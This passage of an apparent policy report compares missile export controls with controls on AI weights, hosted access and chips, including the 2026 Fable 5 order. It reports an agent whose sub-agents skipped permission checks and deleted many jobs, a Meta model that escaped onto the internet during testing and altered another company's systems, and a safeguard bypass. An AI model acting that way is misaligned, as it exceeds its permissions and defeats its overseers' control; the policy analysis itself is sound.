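The technology entries also apply to production facilities. They cover technical data, such as blueprints, formulae and algorithms, and technical assistance, such as training, working knowledge and consulting. The MTCR Guidelines call for "as great a degree of scrutiny and control" over design and production technology as over the equipment, as far as national law permits. Read literally, this means a government that refuses to export a Scud plant should also refuse to export a full set of drawings for one, although the ban mentions only facilities. A licence to export a missile does not automatically cover information on how to make another.

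### Email, cloud storage and teaching

Customs officers can stop a crate of jigs but not technical knowledge shared over the phone. For *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts*, Bromley and Maletta (2018) interviewed officials, companies and universities in the European Union about intangible transfers, in which someone sends controlled data electronically or passes on controlled knowledge in person.

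Governments disagreed on what counted as an export. Some held that a traveler who opened an email containing controlled data abroad had exported the data. Others saw no violation if the traveler showed it to nobody. For cloud storage, Germany considered where the server was, while Britain considered where the person reading the data was. If a German firm and a British firm had both stored missile drawings on a server in Singapore for their own staff at home, only the German firm would have exported them. The United States exempts some cloud software if encryption prevents the cloud provider from accessing it, according to WorldECR (2025).

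Teaching was even harder to control. Britain required most foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects to get a security certificate before they could enroll. Dutch courts ruled that screening students by nationality was discriminatory unless an international obligation required it. The authorities could therefore screen students with plausible links to North Korea's nuclear program, which was under UN sanctions, but not those with links to other worrying countries' programs.

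Enforcement depended heavily on exporters' honesty. As Bromley and Maletta explain, a license can require a company to record every transfer, but an inspector may have no way to tell whether the records are false. Dutch customs officials could demand strong security for data in the cloud but were unsure how to check it. Cloud providers often refused to take responsibility for their customers' compliance.

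Some of these national rules may have changed since 2018, but the difficulty remains and extends to AI. SIPRI's *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models* notes that some companies and researchers may not realize they are exporters. It recommends that governments publish how they interpret terms such as "required" and "specially designed".

Export Compliance Daily (2024) covered a proposal by researchers that MTCR members issue guidance on the risks posed by new commercial space companies and stress controls on intangible transfers. A year later, *Intangible Threats* (Montiel, 2025), a graduate student's essay, still described the Annex's recommendations on intangible transfers as "brief and often ineffective". It proposes a third category for expertise, with licenses for specialists who plan to share controlled knowledge abroad and secure computer systems for missile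 research. But the Annex already covers training and working knowledge, and a third category would not help officials detect knowledge shared in conversation. The secure systems seem more useful, and they resemble the storage conditions in the 2025 weights rule.

The historical cases are more reassuring than the state of enforcement. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first American atomic bomb, but Soviet scientists still needed four years to explode their own. In the 1970s a Chinese company arranged to assemble a Rolls-Royce jet engine locally, hoping to copy it, but largely failed even though the British offered training. Bromley and Maletta conclude that technical data is often of little use without practical know-how, and that both are less useful without controlled goods. These obstacles slow down a determined state, though it can overcome them.

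### The AI counterpart of a missile plant

| Part of missile production | Nearest equivalent for a frontier model |
|---|---|
| An integrated plant | A data center with thousands of linked AI chips |
| Production equipment | The chips and the network that connects them |
| Software that runs the plant | Training code, which divides the work among the chips and recovers from failures |
| Blueprints and formulae | The model's architecture, training methods and prepared data |
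| Working knowledge | Researchers' judgment about what to try and why a training run is going wrong |

A data center that trains a frontier model would probably not be a production facility under the Annex's definition, because it is not "specially designed" for that purpose and can also forecast the weather or recommend videos. An AI chip is more like a flow-forming machine, a general-purpose tool that officials control according to its performance and review case by case. The 2025 American rule treated such chips as part of a plant, but only as a legal means of controlling models trained abroad.

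A government that wanted to ban exports of AI production facilities would have to define them by size. The ban would also cover more than production, because the data center that trains a model can also run it.

Data and know-how are no easier to classify. According to SIPRI, a data set's purpose becomes clearer as developers select, structure and label the data. That helps officials classify a set of labeled radar images, but it helps much less with the trillions of words used to train a general-purpose model. Researchers who change jobs also take years of judgment with them, and licensing cannot reverse that transfer.

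### What a recipient can make from the weights

Model weights can help their owner make other models, whereas a missile can help its owner build a better missile only if engineers take it apart. A government could therefore reasonably ask whether weights are a product or production technology.

The easiest thing to make is a modified version. In fine-tuning, a recipient continues the training on data of its own choosing, perhaps to remove the model's refusals or to improve it at one specialty. Suppose the model has one trillion parameters and the recipient uses 100 million tokens. The standard formula gives

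6 × 10^12 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^20 operations,

which eight chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would finish in about two days. Adjusting every weight would take more memory than one ordinary server has, but the recipient can leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra ones.

Distillation produces a separate and usually smaller model, trained on the original's answers. If the server can produce 10,000 tokens a second across many requests, it will produce a billion tokens in about 28 hours. Training a model with ten billion parameters on them takes

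6 × 10^10 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^19 operations,

or about five hours on the same eight chips. The new model will be weaker, but it will run on much cheaper hardware, and no official will have reviewed it. This is a form of production, and the weights are the main tool. If buyers of weights had to make the missile regime's promise about derivatives, it should name distilled models.

A customer of a hosted model can distill it without the weights by saving its answers and training a second model on them. Having the weights makes distillation easier because the recipient faces no usage limits or monitoring. The recipient can also see the probability that the model gives to every possible next token, which teaches the second model more than the chosen token alone.

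Making a frontier model takes far more computing power than one server can provide. At 10,000 tokens a second, a server would need about 63 years to write 20 trillion tokens of training text. A training run of 10^26 operations would then take its eight chips about 990 years. A recipient with 20,000 chips could do the run in five months, but it would already have the production facility. The weights would mostly save such a company research work, for instance because the model could write practice problems for the company's own model and grade the answers.

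Most troublingly, the model itself may supply the know-how. Unlike the Soviet scientists who worked from Fuchs's documents, a recipient of the weights can ask the model to explain a training method, write the code for its successor and look for the error when a run goes wrong. The Annex describes technical assistance as instruction, working knowledge and consulting, and a capable model provides all three. The finding that data achieves little without know-how may therefore not hold for weights. The hacking models of May 2026 still needed human direction, but the less direction a model needs, the stronger the case for calling its weights production technology.

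A recipient with the training code would still need chips. Weights alone let a recipient make variants and smaller models, but not a rival to the supplier's next model. The missile regime's total ban on transferring production facilities would better fit a package that combined a large cluster with the training code, the data and engineers to teach the buyer how to use them. A company that received all of that would become a frontier developer. The stronger argument for extending the ban to weights is that anyone who holds them can copy them, and so can supply the model to others without a production facility.

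### The November 2026 chip rule

A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote use of American AI chips by Chinese companies and others. It also deleted the unused control list entry for model weights, so the United States now controls equipment used to produce weights but does not list the weights themselves. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) attributes the regulation's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never before seen a BIS rule written by someone outside the bureau.

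An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if it knows the center will provide significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A data center that later takes on such customers also needs a license, and those already serving them have 90 days to get one. Officials review applications case by case. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops, are exempt.

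The regulation also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the required reports are filed. The bureau threatens import restrictions and tighter licensing against countries that tolerate evasion, whereas the MTCR has no penalties of its own.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing power as 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across all data centers that work as one. The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so

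12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

At the rate assumed above, 760 chips would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 operations. But Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, so 760 could support about 23 such setups. The threshold prevents a Chinese company from training a frontier model in one of these data centers without a license, but it allows more than enough chips to run and modify a model the company already has.

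The limit on training will loosen over time unless officials lower the threshold. If the computing needed to reach a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a training run that takes ten years on those chips today would take under five months on them three years from now.

MTCR members refuse all exports of missile production facilities, apply a strong presumption of denial to exports of missiles, and review exports of general-purpose tools case by case. American officials also review remote access to AI computing clusters case by case. They can act against model weights without a control-list entry, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed, but they have no standing rule for weights. If AI chips count as general-purpose tools, case-by-case review is quite close to MTCR practice, and the main difference is the lack of a list entry for weights. If a cluster of thousands of chips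 counts as a production facility, the United States is much more lenient than the MTCR on both the facility and the weights it produces.

Defenders of the chip rule say it closes a gap. The government already required a license to ship these chips to Chinese companies, and the Bureau of Industry and Security calls control of remote access a logical extension. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the most advanced American chips are not for sale to China. Case-by-case review does not rule out such sales, and since January officials have also reviewed sales of the H200 to China case by case.

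Chips are also a practical place to start because inspectors can count them, nobody can send them over the internet, and a developer needs thousands at once.

Lawyers for the industry have raised narrower complaints. Morrison Foerster urges companies to comment on the threshold and on how officials add data centers together. It also calls the government's claims about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal "significant but contestable".

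Chip controls have a more basic weakness. They make a frontier model expensive to build but don't stop anyone from receiving a finished one. The missile regime's founders covered both routes, and the 2025 rule would have too. The United States could close the second route by putting weights back on its export control list. It is much less likely to copy the regime's ban on exporting production plants, because it wants other countries to build data centers with American chips.

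## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

An army has to possess a missile to fire it, so the missile regime can control use by controlling possession. That does not work for AI models, because a company in Nairobi can use an American model while the weights stay on a server in Virginia. A government that refuses to export the weights therefore has to decide separately whether to allow remote use from abroad.

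Commercial space launch is the closest parallel to hosted access in missile control. A country that buys a launch gets its satellite into orbit but never receives the rocket, so officials have no Category I transfer to refuse. Speier used the launch market to defend strict controls on space rockets. The comparison with hosted AI is this report's own. In both cases, the customer benefits from a dangerous system while the owner keeps it and can refuse further orders.

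The comparison with satellite launches fails in several ways. A launch company knows its customers and has months to inspect each satellite, while a model provider answers requests within seconds, often from people it cannot identify. Buying a launch does not teach a satellite operator to build rockets, but a model's answers may contain controlled technical information, and enough of them can train another model. Most importantly, a launch customer cannot use the rocket to attack a target, whereas a hacker can do real damage with a hosted model without obtaining the model itself, unless the provider's safeguards stop the requests. A closer parallel would be a missile owner that fired at targets its customers chose, after checking each one.

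So the case for hosting depends heavily on those checks. In June 2026, American officials decided that one company's checks were not good enough, so they treated access to its models as an export.

### The order of June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump issued an executive order under which AI developers could voluntarily show the government new models before release. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-use model in the same class as Claude Mythos 5.

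Another company, reportedly Amazon, then told officials that it had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's top AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Rozenshtein (2026) presents both this account and Anthropic's in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to have a license to export, re-export or transfer Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Within hours, the company switched both models off for all its customers. Its other models stayed available.

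Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had seen a demonstration in which the bypass turned up a few minor, previously known software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. Sacks described the same bypass as making a cyber weapon operable. There is too little public evidence to show who was right, though more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering defensive work.

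The department partly relented on 26 June. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then restore access to the model for a group of American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt anyone from the requirement for Fable 5.

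On 30 June, the department withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company had agreed in return to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how to release these and future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

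### How a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

Americans could formally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to tell them apart from other users. Suppose 40 million of a model's users are foreign persons and a nationality check catches 99.9 percent of them. The check would miss the other 40,000, and giving each of them access might be an unlicensed export. American law imposes civil penalties even for unintentional export violations, so an imperfect check is a serious legal risk.

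Missile exporters seldom face this problem, because they deliver a few large objects to known buyers. A provider could check every user's passport before launching a model, as banks do before opening accounts, and could then cut off users selectively. But the checks would put off many honest users, and a determined foreign agency could get around them by recruiting or impersonating an American.

### The two legal authorities

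The department acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular transaction. These letters take effect immediately, without public comment, and the department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

It cited two authorities. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

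Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the bureau a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for using that worry to require a license for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The regulation was written to keep technology from agencies such as Russian military intelligence, but under it Anthropic needed a license even to serve an accountant in Toronto.

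It was also not entirely clear what the controlled item was. Commerce named the two models, whereas the 2025 rule had listed weights. Information usually counts as technology only if it is required for some other controlled item, and Commerce did not identify one. The regulatory definition of technology does include the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, so it was not written with today's AI in mind.

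### Whether access is a release

Even if Commerce could control the models, it would still have to show that letting someone use them is an export. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the letter as covering both "sending or taking" a model abroad and the "release of the model" to a foreign national. On a narrow reading, those words apply only when someone receives the weights, so Anthropic could have kept serving its customers. Anthropic took them to cover all access, which was the safer reading for a company facing penalties. The exemption of 26 June suggests that the government read them the same way, since partners who only sent questions to a hosted model would not otherwise have needed one.

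For foreign persons inside the United States, the dispute is over whether using a hosted model involves a "release" of technology or source code, which a deemed export requires. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or code. The essay therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat those answers as a release of the model.

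The bureau's own advice supports the same conclusion for customers abroad. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, companies across the industry have relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026. The bureau can change its position, but companies that built worldwide services on its advice could reasonably have expected a public explanation first.

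Weights are a much easier case than hosted use. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", and a company that sends them abroad is transmitting a file out of the country. A government can therefore block the export of weights without deciding whether hosted use is also an export.

Anthropic could also have invoked an exception, noted in the Harvard Law Review essay, for software that is already widely available. This defense looks weaker than the argument about release. Hundreds of millions of people could use Anthropic's models, but the company had not published the weights or the code, so nobody could freely pass them on.

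### The argument from distillation

The government's best reply is that allowing access may amount to a slow transfer if a foreign laboratory can train its own model on an American model's answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic has complained of Chinese laboratories doing this.

The Harvard Law Review essay compares hosted models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can, with difficulty, reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. The essay argues that if the possibility of such reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, it should not make answering questions through a hosted model a release either.

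This is a good argument about foreign persons inside the United States, but it does not settle the matter for customers abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export. The more general weakness of the distillation theory is that it depends on volume. Suppose that a rival needs a billion tokens of answers and that a heavy user receives 20,000 a day. One user would need

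10^9 / 20,000 = 50,000 days,

or about 137 years. With 5,000 accounts, a laboratory could collect the same material in ten days. Distillation is therefore a reason to limit how much customers can extract and to look for accounts that work together. It is a poor reason to stop an individual from asking for help with a spreadsheet.

### Controlling the answers instead

Another theory treats particular answers, rather than access to the model, as exports. If a model gives a user in a restricted country controlled details of a missile guidance system, the provider has sent that information abroad. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law covers such answers and that the provider is the exporter, even when the user has tricked the model into giving them.

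The Law Reform Institute and a specialist in classifying defense information tested models from four leading American developers. They asked simple questions and did not try to get around safeguards. Every model produced information in at least one category that the specialist thought the State Department's arms-export rules would probably cover. Nobody built anything from the answers to check their accuracy, so the tests don't show whether the information would work.

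This theory fits the law better than a ban on access does, but it is very hard to apply. A specialist may need hours to classify one technical document, and the result can depend on the reader's nationality, so no provider can do that for each answer. The theory also would not have supported the June order as written, because the department restricted the models as a whole rather than particular kinds of answers.

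### Congress and the courts

The House of Representatives had tried to settle the issue of remote use five months before the order, when it passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's access over a network to a controlled item located elsewhere, if the department decides the use could seriously threaten national security.

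The text of the *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026) seems broad enough to cover hosted models. It names no countries, although one sponsor told the House that it concerned people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Most of the debate was about Chinese companies renting American chips. Michael Lawler, who introduced the bill, said that existing export controls "do not apply to remote access".

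Critics of the June order take the bill as evidence that the department lacked this power. Lawler's statement supports their view, but a vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators often pass bills to confirm a power that an agency already claims. The advisory opinions are better evidence because they record how the agency had read its rules.

The bill still needs the Senate's approval. It went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced their own version in December 2025. In its policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, IAPS says the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. That version concerns rented computing infrastructure, so it might not cover a finished model that answers questions.

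The Bureau of Industry and Security avoided part of this problem with its November 2026 chip rule. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule is an end-use control on the chips themselves, so the bureau does not have to call remote use of them an export. The bureau could write a similar rule for weights that an American company wants to install in a foreign data center. But such a rule would not help with a model that runs in Virginia, because no controlled item leaves the country.

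Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the June order. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, and that the model and its answers were informational materials, which American sanctions law protects from some government controls. The company dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's lawyers. Legion v. United States therefore ended without a decision, and the government can still make the same legal claim about another model.

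### The order compared with Category I

The June order was stricter than Category I in one way, because it restricted use as well as possession. It also differed from the missile rule in most other ways. An exporter can read the MTCR's Annex and calculate whether a rocket crosses the threshold, but Anthropic had no published threshold to check before it released Fable 5. The order also did not apply to other companies' models, even though Anthropic said some of them could do the same things.

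A foreign government that wants a Category I missile must give binding undertakings about its use. In June, the department instead obtained commitments from the American seller and, as far as is publicly known, asked foreign governments for nothing. This arrangement is fairly sensible for a hosted model, because the provider can monitor how customers use it, while the customers' governments mostly cannot. But it left allied governments with no way to earn access for their hospitals and banks.

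Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export license applications. He added that the government does its own testing of frontier models, and pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center had tested such models before, but the government had not published which test results would lead to which restrictions.

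In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) describes two standards that the government could have published. Officials could restrict a model only if it gives adversaries something they cannot get elsewhere, or they could restrict any model with a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defense relied on the first standard. The missile regime uses the second, since members presume against exporting a Scud even to a buyer who could get one from North Korea. The second standard is easier to administer, but Hoefer warns that it could cover nearly every frontier model.

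Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could instead publish an entry in a temporary section of the control list once it knows which technical features worry it. Every developer would then face the same rule. To cover hosted use, though, the entry would still need a firmer legal basis than the June letter had.

### From one letter to a licensing system

Other developers were soon affected. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company opposed making such vetting standard practice in the long run, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

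The limited release kept the model from most Americans as well, so it was not an export control, and no formal order required it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that these steps amount to licensing, because a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will not treat a request as optional. Kessler gave that argument some support in July, when he said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

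The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework for that process in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in October, the think tank's vice president for technology policy noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026). The second uncertainty is more serious for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but it could not do the same for future models if the framework barred developers from sharing them.

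"De facto licensing" fairly describes the GPT-5.6 episode, in which a developer waited for approval before releasing its model widely. It is less clear that the government has a settled system. Under a licensing system, applicants normally know what they must show and receive a decision they can challenge, and the administration has not publicly offered either. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

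### Refusing the weights and sharing the benefits

Hosting lets a government refuse to export weights while still giving foreigners most of the models' benefit. A bank in Lisbon can have a hosted model check its software without being able to copy the model or train away its refusals. The provider can also give customers different levels of access, as Anthropic did when it first restored Mythos 5 for a few critical organizations, and can keep checking what customers do. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, partly to study attempts to get around the safeguards. GAO found that exported cruise missiles and drones were checked far less.

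These checks will sometimes fail. Anthropic doubts that any provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to bypasses, so it tries to make bypasses narrow or expensive and to catch attackers quickly. If a bypass works, the provider can fix the safeguard or close the account, but it cannot take back weights that a buyer has already copied. In the worked example of licensing decisions above, being able to fix the safeguard or close the account lowers *H*, the harm from misuse, so a government can accept a higher risk from each customer. Some harms happen too fast for this to help. For example, closing an account does not erase instructions that a user has already saved.

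A government can also cut off customers who have done nothing wrong. In June, a foreign hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it within hours. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the episode led foreign governments and businesses to see dependence on American AI as a risk, and rivals were soon promoting models that customers could run themselves.

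Under the missile rule, the recipient promises not to misuse or copy the item. If the United States wants other countries to accept hosted access in place of weights, it will probably have to make a promise too, that it won't withdraw access without good reason. It could publish the grounds for a suspension, give existing customers notice except in an emergency, and require providers to verify identities in advance for the most dangerous functions, so that it could cut off one customer or country without cutting off everyone. Customers of a hosted model need more protection than launch customers because the model stops as soon as the provider switches it off, whereas a satellite already in orbit keeps working even if the launch company refuses the next order.

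## Copying, theft and publication of weights

Refusing to export a missile keeps it where it is, but refusing to export weights works only if nobody steals a copy and the developer doesn't publish one. Sherman (2026) writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls have historically been far less effective for software and data than for physical goods.

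Missiles are also easier to track than weights after an approved sale. Inspectors can count the buyer's missiles, and once the buyer fires one, it is gone. Copying weights costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place.

### What one leak does

Two calculations, both invented for this report, show why this matters for licensing. First, suppose that someone copies a one-terabyte model over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data center. A byte is eight bits, so the transfer takes

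8 × 10^12 / 10^10 = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes.

Second, suppose that a government approves 50 holders of the weights, and that each has a 1 percent chance of leaking them, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39,

or about 39 percent. If the 1 percent is a yearly risk, the chance of a leak within five years is about 92 percent.

A 1 percent risk of diversion is much more tolerable for missiles than for weights. If 50 buyers held ten missiles each, the government would expect to lose five of the 500, and it could stop selling after the first diversion. A single leaked copy of the weights can supply everyone who wants one, and after that, refusing new applicants mostly keeps the model from honest buyers.

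To keep the total risk below 5 percent, the government could approve only five such holders. It could approve nearly all 50 only if each had a risk of about 0.1 percent. These figures may be too optimistic, because a thief can pick the holder with the worst security. The developer's own data centers count as holders too, so the risk is above zero even if the government refuses every application.

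In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a copy on a public message board.

### Replicas and derivatives

Buyers of Category I missiles must promise, through their governments, not to copy the item or pass on any replica or derivative without the supplier's consent. A buyer of model weights could not keep that promise literally, because a server copies the weights every time it loads them onto its chips. A workable version would allow copies only on named machines.

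The word "derivative" needs a boundary as well. The table gives one plausible reading.

| What the buyer passes on | Replica or derivative? | How a supplier could recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Replica | Its digital fingerprint matches the original's |
| A copy with fewer bits per weight | Replica in substance | The fingerprint differs, but the numbers still line up |
| A fine-tuned copy | Derivative | Most of its weights are close to the original's |
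| A distilled model | Derivative, if the promise names distillation | Indirect signs, such as odd answers that both models give |
| The model's answers | Probably neither | Usually nothing |

The last row leaves a gap. A buyer could give another state a billion tokens of answers, and that state could use them to train a distilled model. To close the gap, the supplier would have to restrict bulk transfers of answers too.

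A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short number computed from a file. It identifies only exact copies, because changing a single weight changes the hash. A supplier could do better by making different tiny changes to the weights in each buyer's copy, so that it could trace a leaked file to its source. It could also train the model to give odd answers to a few secret questions, then ask a suspected copy those questions over the internet. An unrelated model with a 1 in 100 chance of giving each odd answer would match on five questions about once in ten billion tries.

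A buyer can try to remove identifying marks in the weights with further training. The marks are also useless against a state that runs its copy in secret, because the supplier can't inspect the file or put test questions to the model.

Special hardware could prevent some copying. The supplier would encrypt the weights and release the key only to chips that prove, with a signed report, that they are running approved software. Inspectors could check those reports, the seals on the machines and the records of data leaving the building. A government laboratory might eventually get around the protection, as with the household robot that carries encrypted weights.

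None of these methods can prove that no other copy exists. The promise is most believable if the supplier keeps control of the hardware, an arrangement similar to hosted access.

### How well developers protect their weights

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has a five-level scale for the security of model weights. A developer at level 3 can keep out criminal groups, but only levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop state hackers. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the Financial Times reported in early December 2026 that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3.

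Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact level, but Anthropic had already conceded the main point in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of a 186-page company document, explains that Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that exploit previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers.

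Anthropic lists ten controls. For example, two people must approve any access to the weights, privileged users of its cloud systems must log in again every hour, and the network limits how fast data can leave. At one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte would take more than 11 days instead of 13 minutes, which would give monitoring staff a chance to notice. Anthropic removed caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version without saying which six.

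One incident in the document shows how a copy might escape notice. Anthropic was not logging one employee's use of AI when the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone, whereas copying a file would have left nothing missing. The company has since added controls that would very likely have kept the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still does not cover all use of sensitive clusters.

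Spies can also get into an AI lab by taking a job there. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied to work there and that it expected more to do so. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for roles that involve watching its own staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the Superintelligence Lab's building.

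The known break-ins of 2026 gave intruders access to models or employee accounts, but there is no public sign that they took weights. In April, outsiders got into Claude Mythos Preview, reportedly by guessing where it was (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Anthropic's August document describes what was probably the same incident. Contractors at data-labeling companies used a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key and could access the model for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it. In July, the security startup Hacktron took over two OpenAI employees' accounts (Harjas 2026, *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*).

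The absence of a known theft is only mildly reassuring, because a state that had copied a model's weights would have strong reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might never find out.

A presumption of denial would therefore work better against a company or a small state than against a country with highly skilled hackers, which could try to steal what it could not buy. Anthropic expects stealing weights to become more attractive as it closes other ways of extracting its models' abilities, and a ban on legal sales would presumably have a similar effect.

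A government that wants a strict export rule also needs a security rule for developers. The 2025 American rule imposed security conditions only on companies that used its license exception. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks that the companies could do much more and that the government should require them to.

### Public-domain and basic-research exemptions

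A developer can also legally end control over its weights by publishing them, because the MTCR's Annex exempts public-domain software and technology, even if they are under copyright. The exemption would cover GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026 under the permissive MIT license, but not a model whose license banned redistribution, even if anyone could download it.

The exemption does not apply to equipment. A company that offered free rockets to anyone would still need an export license for each one. The drafters of a rule for weights would therefore need to classify them carefully. Publication would release weights from control if the rule called them technology, as the 2025 American rule did, and copied the Annex's exemptions, but not if it listed them as complete systems alongside rockets.

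The Annex's definitions do not settle which classification is right. The Annex defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions. Model weights fit this definition awkwardly because they are stored as a file of numbers.

The Annex also exempts basic scientific research, meaning work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not aimed primarily at a specific practical goal. A paper on why larger networks learn better would probably qualify, but the weights of a commercial model probably would not, because the developer trained the model in order to sell it. A university might argue that it had trained a model purely to study how networks learn, but few universities can afford to train a frontier model, so this exemption matters far less for weights than the public-domain one.

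That exemption probably does little to weaken the missile regime, since governments keep the most useful missile designs secret and companies have few reasons to publish the rest. But some AI developers publish weights as part of their business, so the same exemption would leave the finished product uncontrolled.

### Arguments about licensing publication

A government could instead require developers to get a license before they publish the weights of a dangerous model. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues for something close to this in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). The American government's voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude open-weight models, which he finds illogical. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta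 plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less strictly.

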